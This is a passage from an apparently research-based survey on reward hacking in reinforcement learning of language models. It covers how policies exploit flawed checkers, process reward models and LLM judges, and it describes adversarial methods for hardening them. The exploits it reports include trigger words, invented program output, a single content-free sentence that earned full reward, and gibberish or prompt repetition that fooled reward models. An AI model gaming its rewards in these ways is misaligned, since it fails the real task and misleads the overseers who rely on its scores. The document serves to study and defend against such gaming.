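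### Random errors mostly slow learning

A common reply is that reinforcement learning tolerates a noisy reward. This is largely true if the detector's mistakes are random, meaning that they depend only on whether a response is correct and on nothing else about it. A correct response then earns an average reward of 1 minus the false-alarm rate, and a wrong one earns 1 minus the recall. The difference between the two is

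J = recall − false-alarm rate.

A detector with 80% recall and 10% false alarms has a J of 0.7, so correct answers still get a higher average reward than wrong ones, but the gap is 70% of what a perfect detector would give. The policy learns to answer correctly, but more slowly. It learns nothing if J is zero, and it learns to give wrong answers if J is negative.

Gupta and Joshi collect experiments that mostly fit this account. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a set of competition problems with the rewards reversed for 40% of the training questions, which makes J only 0.2. Without the reversals it reached 75.9%, and with half the rewards reversed it did not learn. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although J was still 0.4. Missed errors also hurt performance more than false alarms did. At a J of 0.3, a coding policy scored 16.0 when most of the reward's mistakes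 were false alarms and 14.6 when most were missed errors, compared with 20.8 for a clean reward. A policy that learns slowly may also not catch up before training ends.

The reply does not carry over easily to detectors trained on planted errors, because their misses follow patterns. For example, a detector trained only on swapped names might miss invented facts in summaries. A fixed detector also usually gives the same response the same score each time, so its misses don't average out over repeated attempts.

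### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) compared random and systematic errors in the reward. The researchers trained two policies, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, to solve sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program computed the right answers, so the researchers could build specific faults into the reward and still track true accuracy. They set the difficulty so that both policies started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with a correct reward.

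The checker's random mistakes mostly delayed learning. Its systematic false alarms did too, even in an extreme test where it rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo found a way to confuse the program that identified the language. Both then learned arithmetic.

Systematic missed errors did more damage. One checker accepted answers close to the right one. With a 10% tolerance, for example, it would accept anything between about 71.7 and 87.6 when the answer was 79.637. By about step 50 of 500, the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer the policy produced, so nearly every response to a problem earned the same reward. Since the training algorithm compares each response with the others in its group, little training signal remained, and accuracy stopped improving well below the clean run's.

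Other checkers accepted any response that contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy began its answers with it and still did mostly correct arithmetic. When the word was "python", the policy wrote code for the sum and then made up the output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a correct reward.

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage. They score each response against the others in its group using the correct reward, then average the scores of the responses that contain the trigger. Suppose a policy writes two right answers, which score +1 each, and two wrong ones, which score −1 each. If "Certainly" appears in both right answers and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is 1/3. If code appears only in the two wrong answers, its conditional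 advantage is −1. The researchers repeated the experiment with many three-token triggers. Triggers that were common at the start led to collapse if their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau if it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage mostly disappeared before the policy could exploit them.

A detector with higher recall before training can still produce worse results when a policy is trained against it. The researchers halved the range of near misses that the checker accepted, so that it accepted only those that were too high or only those that were too low. This checker caught more errors at the start, but training against it gave worse results, probably because the reward pushed the policy consistently to one side of the right answer.

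### Why a tied miss can also reverse progress

The KL formula does not predict the collapse with "python". The checker gave 1 to both correct answers and missed errors, and in that case the formula predicts that accuracy will rise to a cap. But the formula assumes that training can adjust the probability of each response separately, whereas a real policy learns habits. At the start, ordinary attempts at the sum earned a reward about a fifth of the time, while attempts with the trigger word earned it every time. The habit of writing code therefore had a higher average reward than the habit of doing arithmetic, even though no wrong answer scored higher than a correct one.

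Training can also make missed errors more common relative to correct answers before it reaches the optimum. In a simple policy with one adjustable number for each kind of response, an ordinary gradient step raises the number for a rewarded kind in proportion to how often that kind occurs. In the first invented example, missed errors are five times as common as correct answers, so the number for missed errors initially rises five times as fast and the ratio grows. A KL penalty would eventually restore the original ratio, but many developers train without one or stop long before the optimum.

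*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports a similar reversal. Over 20 rounds of reinforcement learning with 320 responses in all, the share of test responses that the verifier accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of test responses that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five repetitions showed the same pattern. If the verifier accepted every correct response, as the reported figures imply, its recall on wrong responses fell from 44% to below 1%. Correct responses and wrong ones that the verifier missed presumably earned the same reward here too, since the verifier only accepts or rejects. However, more than half of the accepted responses were already wrong before reinforcement learning began, so the verifier was unusually easy to exploit from the start.

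### A good process reward model under optimization

Tiwari and colleagues tested what happens when the detector is a process reward model that does well on a fixed test. Of the eleven such models compared earlier on planted and natural errors, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored highest on the natural ones. The team ran three kinds of test on it and on models from the Skywork family.

For the static test, GPT-4o edited the solutions or the questions. Harmless edits, such as rewording a step, changed the Qwen model's score by 0.03 or less on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding an unfounded assumption to a solution lowered the score by 0.78, and changing the numbers in the question so that they no longer matched the solution lowered it by 0.85. But many solutions with an unfounded assumption kept a high score, and pairing a solution with an unrelated question lowered the score by only 0.32.

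In the second test, an optimizer searched for strings of text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. It succeeded with the smallest Skywork model, raising the average score on new problems from 0.31 to 0.92. It failed with the Qwen model, where the strings slightly lowered the scores.

The third test used reinforcement learning to train a policy built on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to solve problems from AIME, a difficult American high-school mathematics competition. The reward model's score was the only reward. With the Qwen reward model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy had learned to give the same response to every problem: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

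That sentence contains no false statement, so a reward model that looks for the first wrong step finds none. The model scores a whole solution by its lowest-scoring step, so adding a step can lower the score but never raise it. The response still fails because it leaves out the solution. Editing one step of a finished solution never produces such a response, so a detector trained only on pairs of original and edited solutions would not learn to penalize incompleteness.

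With the smallest Skywork model as the reward, the policy wrote long solutions that looked sophisticated but were wrong. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. To find out how much of the gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained policy's solutions to a later year's problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The policy before training had averaged 0.246, so rewording removed 43% of the gain (0.169 of 0.395). Since accuracy hardly moved, the remaining 57% may come from other features that survive rewording, such as the number of steps, rather than from better reasoning.

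AIME is very hard for a policy of this size, so training had few correct solutions to reinforce. The setting is close to the first invented example, and a policy that starts with more correct answers might do better. But *VeriGate* (2026) found that policies also exploit process reward models on easier material. Gupta and Joshi list a 1.5-billion-parameter policy whose accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 71.1% to 31.2% when the process reward model replaced the check on final answers. In one of *VeriGate*'s examples, the policy's neatly structured solution received a high process score despite a basic error in its reasoning.

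Language models that judge whole answers have similar weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe one policy that came to answer almost entirely with a stock phrase that its judge accepted. Against another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers. When researchers deliberately gave judges eight biases, policies exploited six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two.

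### Missed errors that did little harm

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from natural missed errors in code. Zhang (*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 short Python tasks, using unit tests as the reward. One group of policies trained with the tasks' original tests, about three per task, which let some wrong programs through. The other group trained with about a hundred additional tests per task instead. Everything else was the same, and Zhang specified the main analysis in advance.

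The weak tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points. But on tasks that neither group had trained on, the policies trained with the weak tests did only 0.2 points worse than the other group, and the experiment makes a true gap above 0.75 points unlikely. Programs that passed the weak tests but failed the additional ones made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Zhang audited all 2,821 such programs and found that 48% were definitely wrong. Most of the others had failed because of faults in the additional tests or disputable conventions, so the weak tests missed fewer real errors than these percentages suggest.

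Most of these errors existed before training. In nine of the eleven most persistent cases, among programs that passed the weak tests, the untrained models produced the same wrong output at least as often as the trained policies did. In the largest of these cases, all 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were different, so the policy had not converged on a single program.

Unlike the trigger words, Zhang's missed errors don't carry over between tasks. A wrong program that passes three weak tests for one task is useless for the next, whereas the word "python" earned a reward on every problem, so each success made the policy more likely to use it on all of them. This would explain why Zhang's policies improved on new tasks despite the flawed reward. Zhang's study covers only small models and 400 steps, although Gupta and Joshi report that the share of missed errors did not grow over 800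 steps either.

Errors tied to single problems can still do harm if they also cause correct work to be rejected. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaced correct answers in the answer key with wrong ones that the model had produced, so the checker accepted the model's mistakes and rejected the correct answers. The average training reward was 149% higher than with the correct key, because the model already tended to give those wrong answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong and by 9.8 points when all of it was. In a similar experiment, *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that Qwen models trained with almost entirely corrupted keys still improved on new problems, while Llama models earned high rewards but did worse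 on new problems.

Some reward errors may help training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that a policy can get stuck for an arbitrarily long time near responses of middling quality, because their reward is high enough that training makes them more likely. A detector that scores these responses too low could keep the policy improving. Whether an error helps or harms therefore depends on the detector, the starting policy and the training algorithm.

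### Recall falls as policies improve

A detector can also lose recall without any optimization against it, because the policy gets better. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025), 15 language models solved problems and then judged one another's solutions without an answer key. When Qwen2.5-72B judged mathematics, it rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers used only problems that every model had answered incorrectly at least once.

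Weaker models more often contradicted themselves or made other obvious mistakes. Stronger models tended to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. Judges have trouble with these solutions because nothing later in the solution conflicts with the error. A detector trained on isolated edits would have trouble for the same reason.

Recall may have dropped from 68% to 17% partly because the judge and the stronger solver are both Qwen models and share blind spots. But recall fell with stronger solvers for nearly all the judges, in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. If the false-alarm rate were 5% throughout, J would fall from 0.63 to 0.12. Even if the misses were random, the reward would then carry about a fifth of its earlier signal, at the stage when the remaining errors were hardest to find.

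Zhou and colleagues compared finished models, so their result does not show how recall changes as one policy trains. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) comes closer because it checked policies during training. The policies answered medical and scientific questions, and a language model checked each answer against a list of criteria. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that this checker credited as met. Every 25 steps, the researchers had three stronger models recheck the newly credited criteria. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three models judged that the answer did not meet the criterion.

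| Checker | Subject | Wrong share of new credits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weaker) | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini (weaker) | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (stronger) | Medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B (stronger) | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker checker, training increasingly rewarded claims of success that the panel rejected. On a separate medical benchmark, the policy's performance peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. Rewards for claims the panel rejected also increased when training larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

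The kinds of missed error hardly changed during training. In about a third, the answer met only part of a criterion, such as giving one of two required facts. In another third, the checker credited something the answer left unstated, and in the rest it accepted a related idea in place of the required one. Many of these errors are omissions, which edits to finished text seldom imitate. The stronger and weaker checkers made the same kinds of mistake, but the weaker one made about seven times as many.

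Training with a more accurate checker still left errors that no criterion covered. In Gupta and Joshi's study, judges who compared answers without the criteria preferred the untrained policy to the one trained with this checker on 78% of prompts. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. A detector trained on a fixed list of planted errors has the same limitation if the list omits an important kind of error.

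It is harder to tell whether training creates new errors or makes old ones more common. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied questions about images with a reward that strongly favored refusing to answer. A judge classified up to 48% of the trained policy's outputs as reward hacking. In several settings, the share was even higher among outputs that earned more reward than the starting policy's output for the same question. Yao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning actively creates failures, but the starting policy might have occasionally produced the same outputs if the researchers had sampled it many times. The KL formula requires only that these outputs start with a probability above zero, which it then multiplies.

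Gupta and Joshi argue that tests on fixed outputs may understate how often a policy produces exploitable missed errors, but add that nobody has measured this directly in reinforcement learning. Egashira and colleagues tracked missed errors throughout training, but they had built those errors into the checker. Mahmoud and colleagues tracked naturally occurring ones, but they measured how many new credits were wrong, which is closer to precision than to recall. The survey also cites a process reward model that lost accuracy as training went on. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and several of the main results come from a single run or a single pair of policy and judge.

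### Optimizing against a detector built on planted errors

No published experiment appears to have trained a policy against a detector built on planted errors and then tracked the natural errors that the detector missed. Srivastava and colleagues trained reward models on deliberate edits and improved best-of-n selection, but they did not track missed errors during reinforcement learning. The detectors that policies exploited in the experiments above either learned mostly from other data or were not trained for detection.

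A similar experiment had a more hopeful result. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023) trained a policy to summarize XSum articles, rewarded by a model that judges whether the article supports the summary. That model had learned from natural language inference data, for which people often write false statements on request, as they did for SNLI. Human raters found the resulting summaries considerably more consistent with the articles than those of strong baselines. Training also kept the policy close to its original way of writing summaries, which limited how far it could shift toward errors the reward model missed.

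The claim that policies will exploit detectors trained on planted errors is an inference from two sets of findings. These detectors often miss natural errors, and policies can exploit missed errors that they know how to produce. No one has measured whether policies can exploit the particular errors these detectors miss.

Whether optimization turns a missed error into reward hacking probably depends on the kind of error. A misread number in one problem resembles Zhang's faulty programs, because repeating it earns nothing on the next problem. But a policy could add plausible, unsupported details to every summary, and leaving out the difficult part of a solution would work on almost any problem. Detectors trained on swapped names or altered steps are likely to be weak at catching both of these errors.

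## Training detectors on the policy's own errors

A developer can also train a detector on errors that the policy makes, including those that appear only after optimization. These examples match what the detector will have to judge, but they lack the automatic labels that make planted errors attractive. When the policy writes a response that the detector scores highly, the developer needs another way to find out whether the response is wrong.

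Training a detector on new errors can also make it forget old ones. Even if it rejects every error the last policy learned to exploit, it may still fail against the next policy. A convincing test therefore optimizes a new policy against the retrained detector, rather than only showing the detector more examples of the errors it was just trained on.

### Asking a user about high-scoring behavior

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, proposed an early version of this approach for simulated agents, such as a car in a racing game. Their method, ReQueST, works as follows:

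1. A model learns from recorded behavior how the environment responds to actions.
2. An optimizer uses that model to invent behavior that the current reward model scores highly. Other searches look for low-scoring behavior, unfamiliar behavior, and behavior on which several copies of the reward model disagree.
3. A user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. The copies of the reward model retrain on all the labels collected so far, and the search starts again.

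Each search maximizes J(τ) + λ log p(τ), where τ is a sequence of states and actions, J(τ) measures how well τ meets the search objective, and p(τ) is the probability of τ under the learned model. A larger λ keeps the behavior more realistic. In the racing game, the search produced incomprehensible behavior unless the researchers restricted the search to sequences that the learned model could generate.

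In one task, an agent had to reach a goal on a flat map and avoid a trap. The first demonstrations moved up and to the right to reach the goal, so the reward model gave high scores to positions farther in that direction. The search proposed positions in the far corner, and the user corrected the reward model by labeling them neutral. The final reward model recognized every unsafe position. A new agent that used it to plan from a different starting point never entered the trap. Two comparison methods, which collected labels only on behavior in the original environment, produced agents that failed 75% of the time.

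The "user" was a program that knew the true reward, so the labels were always right. The researchers had also designed the task so that agents in the original environment rarely came near the trap. When the starting point stayed the same, ReQueST did no better than the other methods and sometimes did worse. Removing the high-scoring behavior from the queries did not hurt performance on this task either, but removing the behavior on which the reward models disagreed did.

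### Searching for responses that a reward model overrates

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, replace the user with a second reward model. Their method, Adv-RM, trains an adversarial policy to find responses that a target reward model overrates:

1. For each prompt x, compute T(x), the target's average score for ordinary responses.
2. Train the adversarial policy with reinforcement learning. If a response y scores above T(x), its reward is r₁(x, y) − λr₂(x, y), where r₁ is the target's score and r₂ is the second model's. Otherwise the reward is much lower. The researchers tried values of λ from 8 to 12, which favors responses that the second model scores very low.
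3. Keep the responses that score above T(x) and on which the two models disagree far more than usual.
4. Pair each one with an ordinary response that the target scores above average, and label the ordinary response as better.
5. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data, train a new reward model from scratch, and attack that one in turn.

After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded.

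The label in step 4 is a guess based on the disagreement between the models. The researchers tested it using a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment. Disagreement had almost no correlation with quality on ordinary responses (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 on adversarial ones. Extreme disagreement can therefore identify bad responses, but disagreement would not be a useful label for most of a policy's everyday errors.

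The researchers also attacked three leading reward models. The table shows how often different judges agreed that the adversarial response was worse than the one it was paired with.

| Reward model under attack | People (%) | DeepSeek-R1 (%) | Llama 405B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83 | 71 | 24 |
| Nemotron 340B | 79 | 76 | 82 |

People did not confirm about a fifth of the labels for Nemotron 340B, though these may include pairs they judged similar in quality. The low figure for Llama 405B may mean that the adversarial responses fooled it too. These checks covered only the large reward models. The researchers used smaller reward models to train policies, and they did not report a human check of the negatives (the responses labeled as worse) for the smaller models.

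New policies trained against the strengthened reward models kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as with a standard reward model, as measured by the judge models. In the experiment with a simulated human, the best policy was only slightly better than with standard training, so the main benefit was delaying reward hacking. The strengthened reward model showed little sign of forgetting, with 84.0% accuracy on RewardBench compared with 83.3% for the standard one. Adding more than about 1,000 negatives made the resulting policies worse, which the researchers attribute to a lack of variety. Two rounds took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

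The adversarial policy's errors differed from those of an ordinary policy. It got undeserved high scores from the Skywork model by repeating the prompt, from the 70B Nemotron by putting gibberish in the middle of long responses, and from the 340B Nemotron by leaving out punctuation. Ordinary policies that had trained for too long often still wrote good responses, with quirks such as excessive formatting. Training on the adversarial errors still delayed reward hacking by ordinary policies, so these errors were useful even though they didn't closely match the ordinary ones. But the search can't find responses that both reward models overrate, and models with similar training data may overrate many of the same responses.

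REFORM, the method in Pathmanathan and Huang's *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025), searches for bad responses that score too high and good ones that score too low. It uses two policies, one trained on human preferences and the other on the same preferences reversed. For each token in a response, REFORM considers the five most likely options. It favors the token that lowers the reward when using the normal policy, and the one that raises it when using the reversed policy. Like Crome, which keeps the edited pairs that a first reward model misjudges, REFORM keeps only the responses that the current reward model ranks wrongly. A new reward model then trains on these and the original data.

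REFORM labels each response by which policy wrote it, so the labels are correct only if the normal policy writes good responses and the reversed one writes bad ones. In one example, misspelled instructions for stealing personal data scored 6.03, while the original harmful response scored 2.84. In another, a garbled refusal to help with a cyberattack scored −1.21, below a fluent harmful answer at 2.08. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 rated whether samples of the new responses kept their intended label. No people labeled them, though Pathmanathan and Huang suggest human labeling to improve the examples.

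REFORM provides the clearest evidence of forgetting. The original reward model ranked 68.8% of ordinary test pairs correctly. Fine-tuning it on the new failures alone lowered this to 51.5%, close to guessing, and adding a penalty for changing its internal representations raised accuracy only to 52.3%. Training from scratch on the old and new data together gave 67.0%. Quickly correcting a reward model is therefore likely to damage it unless training still includes the old data.

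The robustness test used planted changes, such as misspelling or repeating harmful words. The new reward model was more robust on average, though not to capitalized words. Pathmanathan and Huang also trained new policies with it, and Gemini rated their outputs slightly less harmful than those of policies trained with the original reward model. But they stopped the reinforcement learning early, so the experiment does not show whether the new reward model would withstand long optimization.

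In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), a generator is trained to write wrong steps that a process reward model will accept. The generator gets −1 if the step is correct and 0 if the reward model catches the error, so it can score above 0 only by fooling the reward model. A program checks whether the step is wrong by comparing its wording, names, numbers and order of operations with a reference solution. This avoids the need for a second reward model, but the program may mark a correct step as wrong if it takes a different route from the reference.

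### Updating the reward model during training

The methods above alternate between finding errors and retraining. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, instead update the reward model at every step of reinforcement learning. Their method, PRIME, starts with two copies of the initial policy, one of which stays frozen. The reward for a token y_t is

r(y_t) = β log[π_φ(y_t) / π_ref(y_t)],

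where π_φ and π_ref are the probabilities that the trainable and frozen copies give the token after the same preceding text. With β = 0.05, a token that the trainable copy considers twice as likely gets a reward of about 0.035. At the start the two copies are identical, so every reward is zero. Training then repeats this loop:

1. The policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems.
2. An answer key or a set of tests checks the final results, and the program drops problems that are too easy or too hard.
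3. The trainable copy learns to give a high total reward to solutions that passed and a low one to solutions that failed.
4. The policy trains on the token rewards combined with the result of the check.

Nobody has to label individual steps. If certain tokens tend to appear in correct solutions, the trainable copy learns to give them higher rewards.

Cui and colleagues compared this with a reward model already trained on 500,000 additional examples generated by Llama and Qwen models. When they froze it, it was highly accurate at first at telling the policy's correct solutions from its wrong ones, but its accuracy fell steadily as the policy trained. When they kept updating it on the policy's solutions, its accuracy rose. The reward model that started as a copy of the policy, with no prior training as a reward model, led to the best policy. Training on other models' outputs therefore did not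 remove the need to keep training on the policy's own.

They attribute the frozen model's decline to the change in the policy's outputs. Some of the decline may have occurred because the remaining errors were harder to detect, rather than because the policy exploited the model. But the updated reward models also scored outputs from an improving policy and became more accurate, so reward models could still learn to detect the policy's errors.

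PRIME also produced better policies. After 240 steps, the policy averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks, compared with 36.9% when it trained only on the result of the check. Each step took about 28% longer with PRIME. The check remained part of the reward throughout, which limited how much the policy could gain by exploiting the reward model, so these results don't show that an updated process reward model would be safe as the only reward.

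PRIME also labels solutions with flawed steps as correct if their final answers match the answer key, and such solutions are common on hard problems.

Checking against an answer key can also label correct solutions as wrong. Suppose a rule-based checker rejects 10% of correct solutions and all wrong ones. If the policy writes 800 correct solutions and 200 wrong ones, the checker rejects 280, of which 80 (29%) are correct. If the policy improves to 950 correct solutions out of 1,000, the checker rejects 145, of which 95 (66%) are correct. As the policy improves, a larger share of the solutions labeled wrong are therefore correct. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct. The checker is much more reliable when it accepts a solution. *Cooper* (2025), which also updates the policy and reward model together, relies on this and reports less reward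 hacking.

A reward model updated only on the policy's recent outputs could stop penalizing errors it used to catch. Suppose a policy learns to skip the hard part of a proof, the reward model learns to penalize this, and the policy stops doing it. Later batches then contain no such proofs, so nothing in the data keeps their scores low, and the policy could start skipping the hard part again. Cui and colleagues update the reward model on each new batch, but they did not test it on errors from earlier in training. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes an update that addresses this problem by training the reward model to tell expert demonstrations from the outputs of all past policies, not just the latest. No one has to confirm that an output is wrong, but the method treats every policy output as worse than the demonstrations, an assumption that becomes less accurate as the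 policy approaches the expert's level.

Occasional corrections may also come too late. Gupta and Joshi describe a test with the trigger words from the arithmetic experiments, in which a trusted reward periodically replaced the faulty one. When the trusted reward was used every ten steps, runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing a collapse required using it every two steps, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

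### Planting errors in the policy's own solutions

A developer can combine the two approaches by planting errors in text that the current policy wrote. *StructReward* (Li, Sun and Zhao, 2026) does this for models that answer questions about images. A stronger language model rewrites exactly one step in each of the policy's solutions that has a correct final answer. The policy then trains to decide whether a solution contains an error, find the changed step, and choose between the original and the altered version.

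The method also uses the policy's natural errors. After each reinforcement learning update, the policy learns to judge its recent solutions as correct or incorrect, using the answer key for labels. Li and colleagues add the planted errors because a natural wrong solution may contain several interacting mistakes, which makes it hard to tell which step caused the wrong answer.

The planted errors keep the policy's wording and preceding steps, so the detector can't find them by a change in writing style. But the stronger model writes the altered step, and the later steps may contradict it. The errors also appear in solutions that the policy got right, which could leave the same gap between planted and natural errors as in Wu and colleagues' self-correction experiment.

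Automatic checks confirm that one step changed and that the program can still parse the solution, but not that the new step is wrong. A rewrite might replace one valid calculation with another. The original solution may also contain an error, because Li and colleagues select it by its final answer.

A policy with 4 billion parameters averaged 64.4% on four benchmarks when trained with the full method and 63.0% when trained without the planted errors. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the difference could be partly due to chance. The benchmarks also measure how well the policy answers questions, not how many errors it detects. Li and colleagues trained the policy to judge solutions but did not use those judgments as a reward, so the experiment tested neither forgetting nor optimization against a detector.

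### Planting errors to fix a known weakness

Simple planted errors can work well when a developer already knows what a judge misses. Some language models that judge responses against a reference answer accept responses with almost no content, such as a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3-70B marked such responses correct as often as 80.6% of the time, and GPT-4o 14.6% of the time.

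One team cut responses off early and trained a judge to reject them. Truncation is one of the easiest ways to damage a response, and the label is usually reliable because the fragment normally ends before the answer. The trained judge accepted only 0.1% of the nearly empty responses. The planted errors are unusually similar to the natural ones here, since both lack an answer. But the team tested the judge only on fixed examples and didn't train a policy against it.

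Another team first searched for short pieces of text that made its judge accept wrong answers, then fine-tuned the judge to reject them. This team did train new policies, and over ten runs the average number of missed errors fell from 655 to 42. The fine-tuned judge also prevented all eight collapses that had occurred on two datasets. However, a new search found other text that made the fine-tuned judges accept 8.75% to 31% of wrong answers. The policies had not found these weaknesses during training, but a longer run or a different policy might. The results come from one combination of policy and judge.

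Correcting a judge this way may also change how strict it is in general, as the second phase of training on real bugs did for the bug detectors. A developer who adds nearly empty responses as negatives should check that the judge still accepts short correct answers and catches detailed wrong ones.

### A test for errors before and after optimization

A developer can test a detector by comparing its recall on planted errors with its recall before and after a policy trains against it:

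1. Fix the detector and its threshold.
2. Train several new policies against it with different random seeds. Continue past the planned stopping point and save outputs throughout.
3. Using the same held-out prompts, collect planted errors, responses by other models, responses by the policy before training, and responses from late in training.
4. Have an independent check judge random samples of both the accepted and the rejected responses.
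5. Sort the errors by type, and calculate recall for each type and the false-alarm rate for each source.
6. After retraining the detector, repeat the test with new policies. Also test it on errors saved from earlier rounds, to see whether it has forgotten them.

Measuring recall requires checking a sample of accepted responses, because they include all the missed errors. Suppose a detector accepts 9,000 of 10,000 late-training responses and rejects 1,000, and people check 300 from each group. They find errors in 10% of the accepted responses and 80% of the rejected ones, which implies about 900 missed errors and 800 caught ones. Recall is then 800/1,700, or 47%. A developer who checked only the rejected responses would see a precision of 80% and might conclude that the detector works well. With 300 checks, the error rate among accepted responses could plausibly be between about 7% and 13%,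 which puts recall between about 40% and 57%. Estimates for individual error types need larger samples.

The check has to be independent of the source of the training labels. If the labels came from an answer key, the check should also examine the reasoning. If they came from a second reward model, people or a program should judge the responses. When human review is too expensive, developers can use a panel of stronger models, as Mahmoud and colleagues did, but models that share a weakness will still miss the same errors.

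The following results are invented, for a detector of errors in mathematical solutions.

| Measure | Planted errors | Other models | Policy before training | Policy late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall on wrong calculations | 95% | 85% | 80% | 78% |
| Recall on misread problems | 90% | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| Recall on missing cases | 85% | 45% | 40% | 5% |
| False alarms | 3% | 6% | 7% | 8% |

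Recall on misread problems is already much lower for other models' errors than for planted ones, so the developer should first change how the generator plants misreadings. Recall on missing cases falls much further during the policy's training. The policy may have learned to exploit the detector's weakness on missing cases, or it may have improved until only the subtlest omissions remained.

A control run can help distinguish between these explanations. The developer trains a second policy with a trusted reward, such as human-checked answers, until it is about as accurate as the first. If the detector also fails to catch the second policy's missing cases, they are probably harder to detect. If it catches many of them, the first policy has probably learned to exploit the detector. If the first policy never becomes as accurate, the developer can compare it with an earlier version of the second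 that had similar accuracy.

Recall can fall even when a policy improves, so the number of missed errors per 1,000 responses also matters. If missed errors become more common while the reward rises, training is making the policy worse in a way the detector misses. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting a trusted reward alongside the training reward, measuring the checker's errors on the policy's outputs at the start and end of training, and using more than one model family.

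A developer with little money for labeling can begin by sampling from the policy before training it. In Zhang's study of weak unit tests, 16 samples per task were enough to predict where the tests would reward wrong programs, and repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of those rewards. So few samples would probably not reveal a response that the policy almost never writes at first, like the single sentence that Tiwari and colleagues' policy learned to give to every problem. Finding those responses requires training a policy against the detector or running a separate search for responses that the detector overrates.
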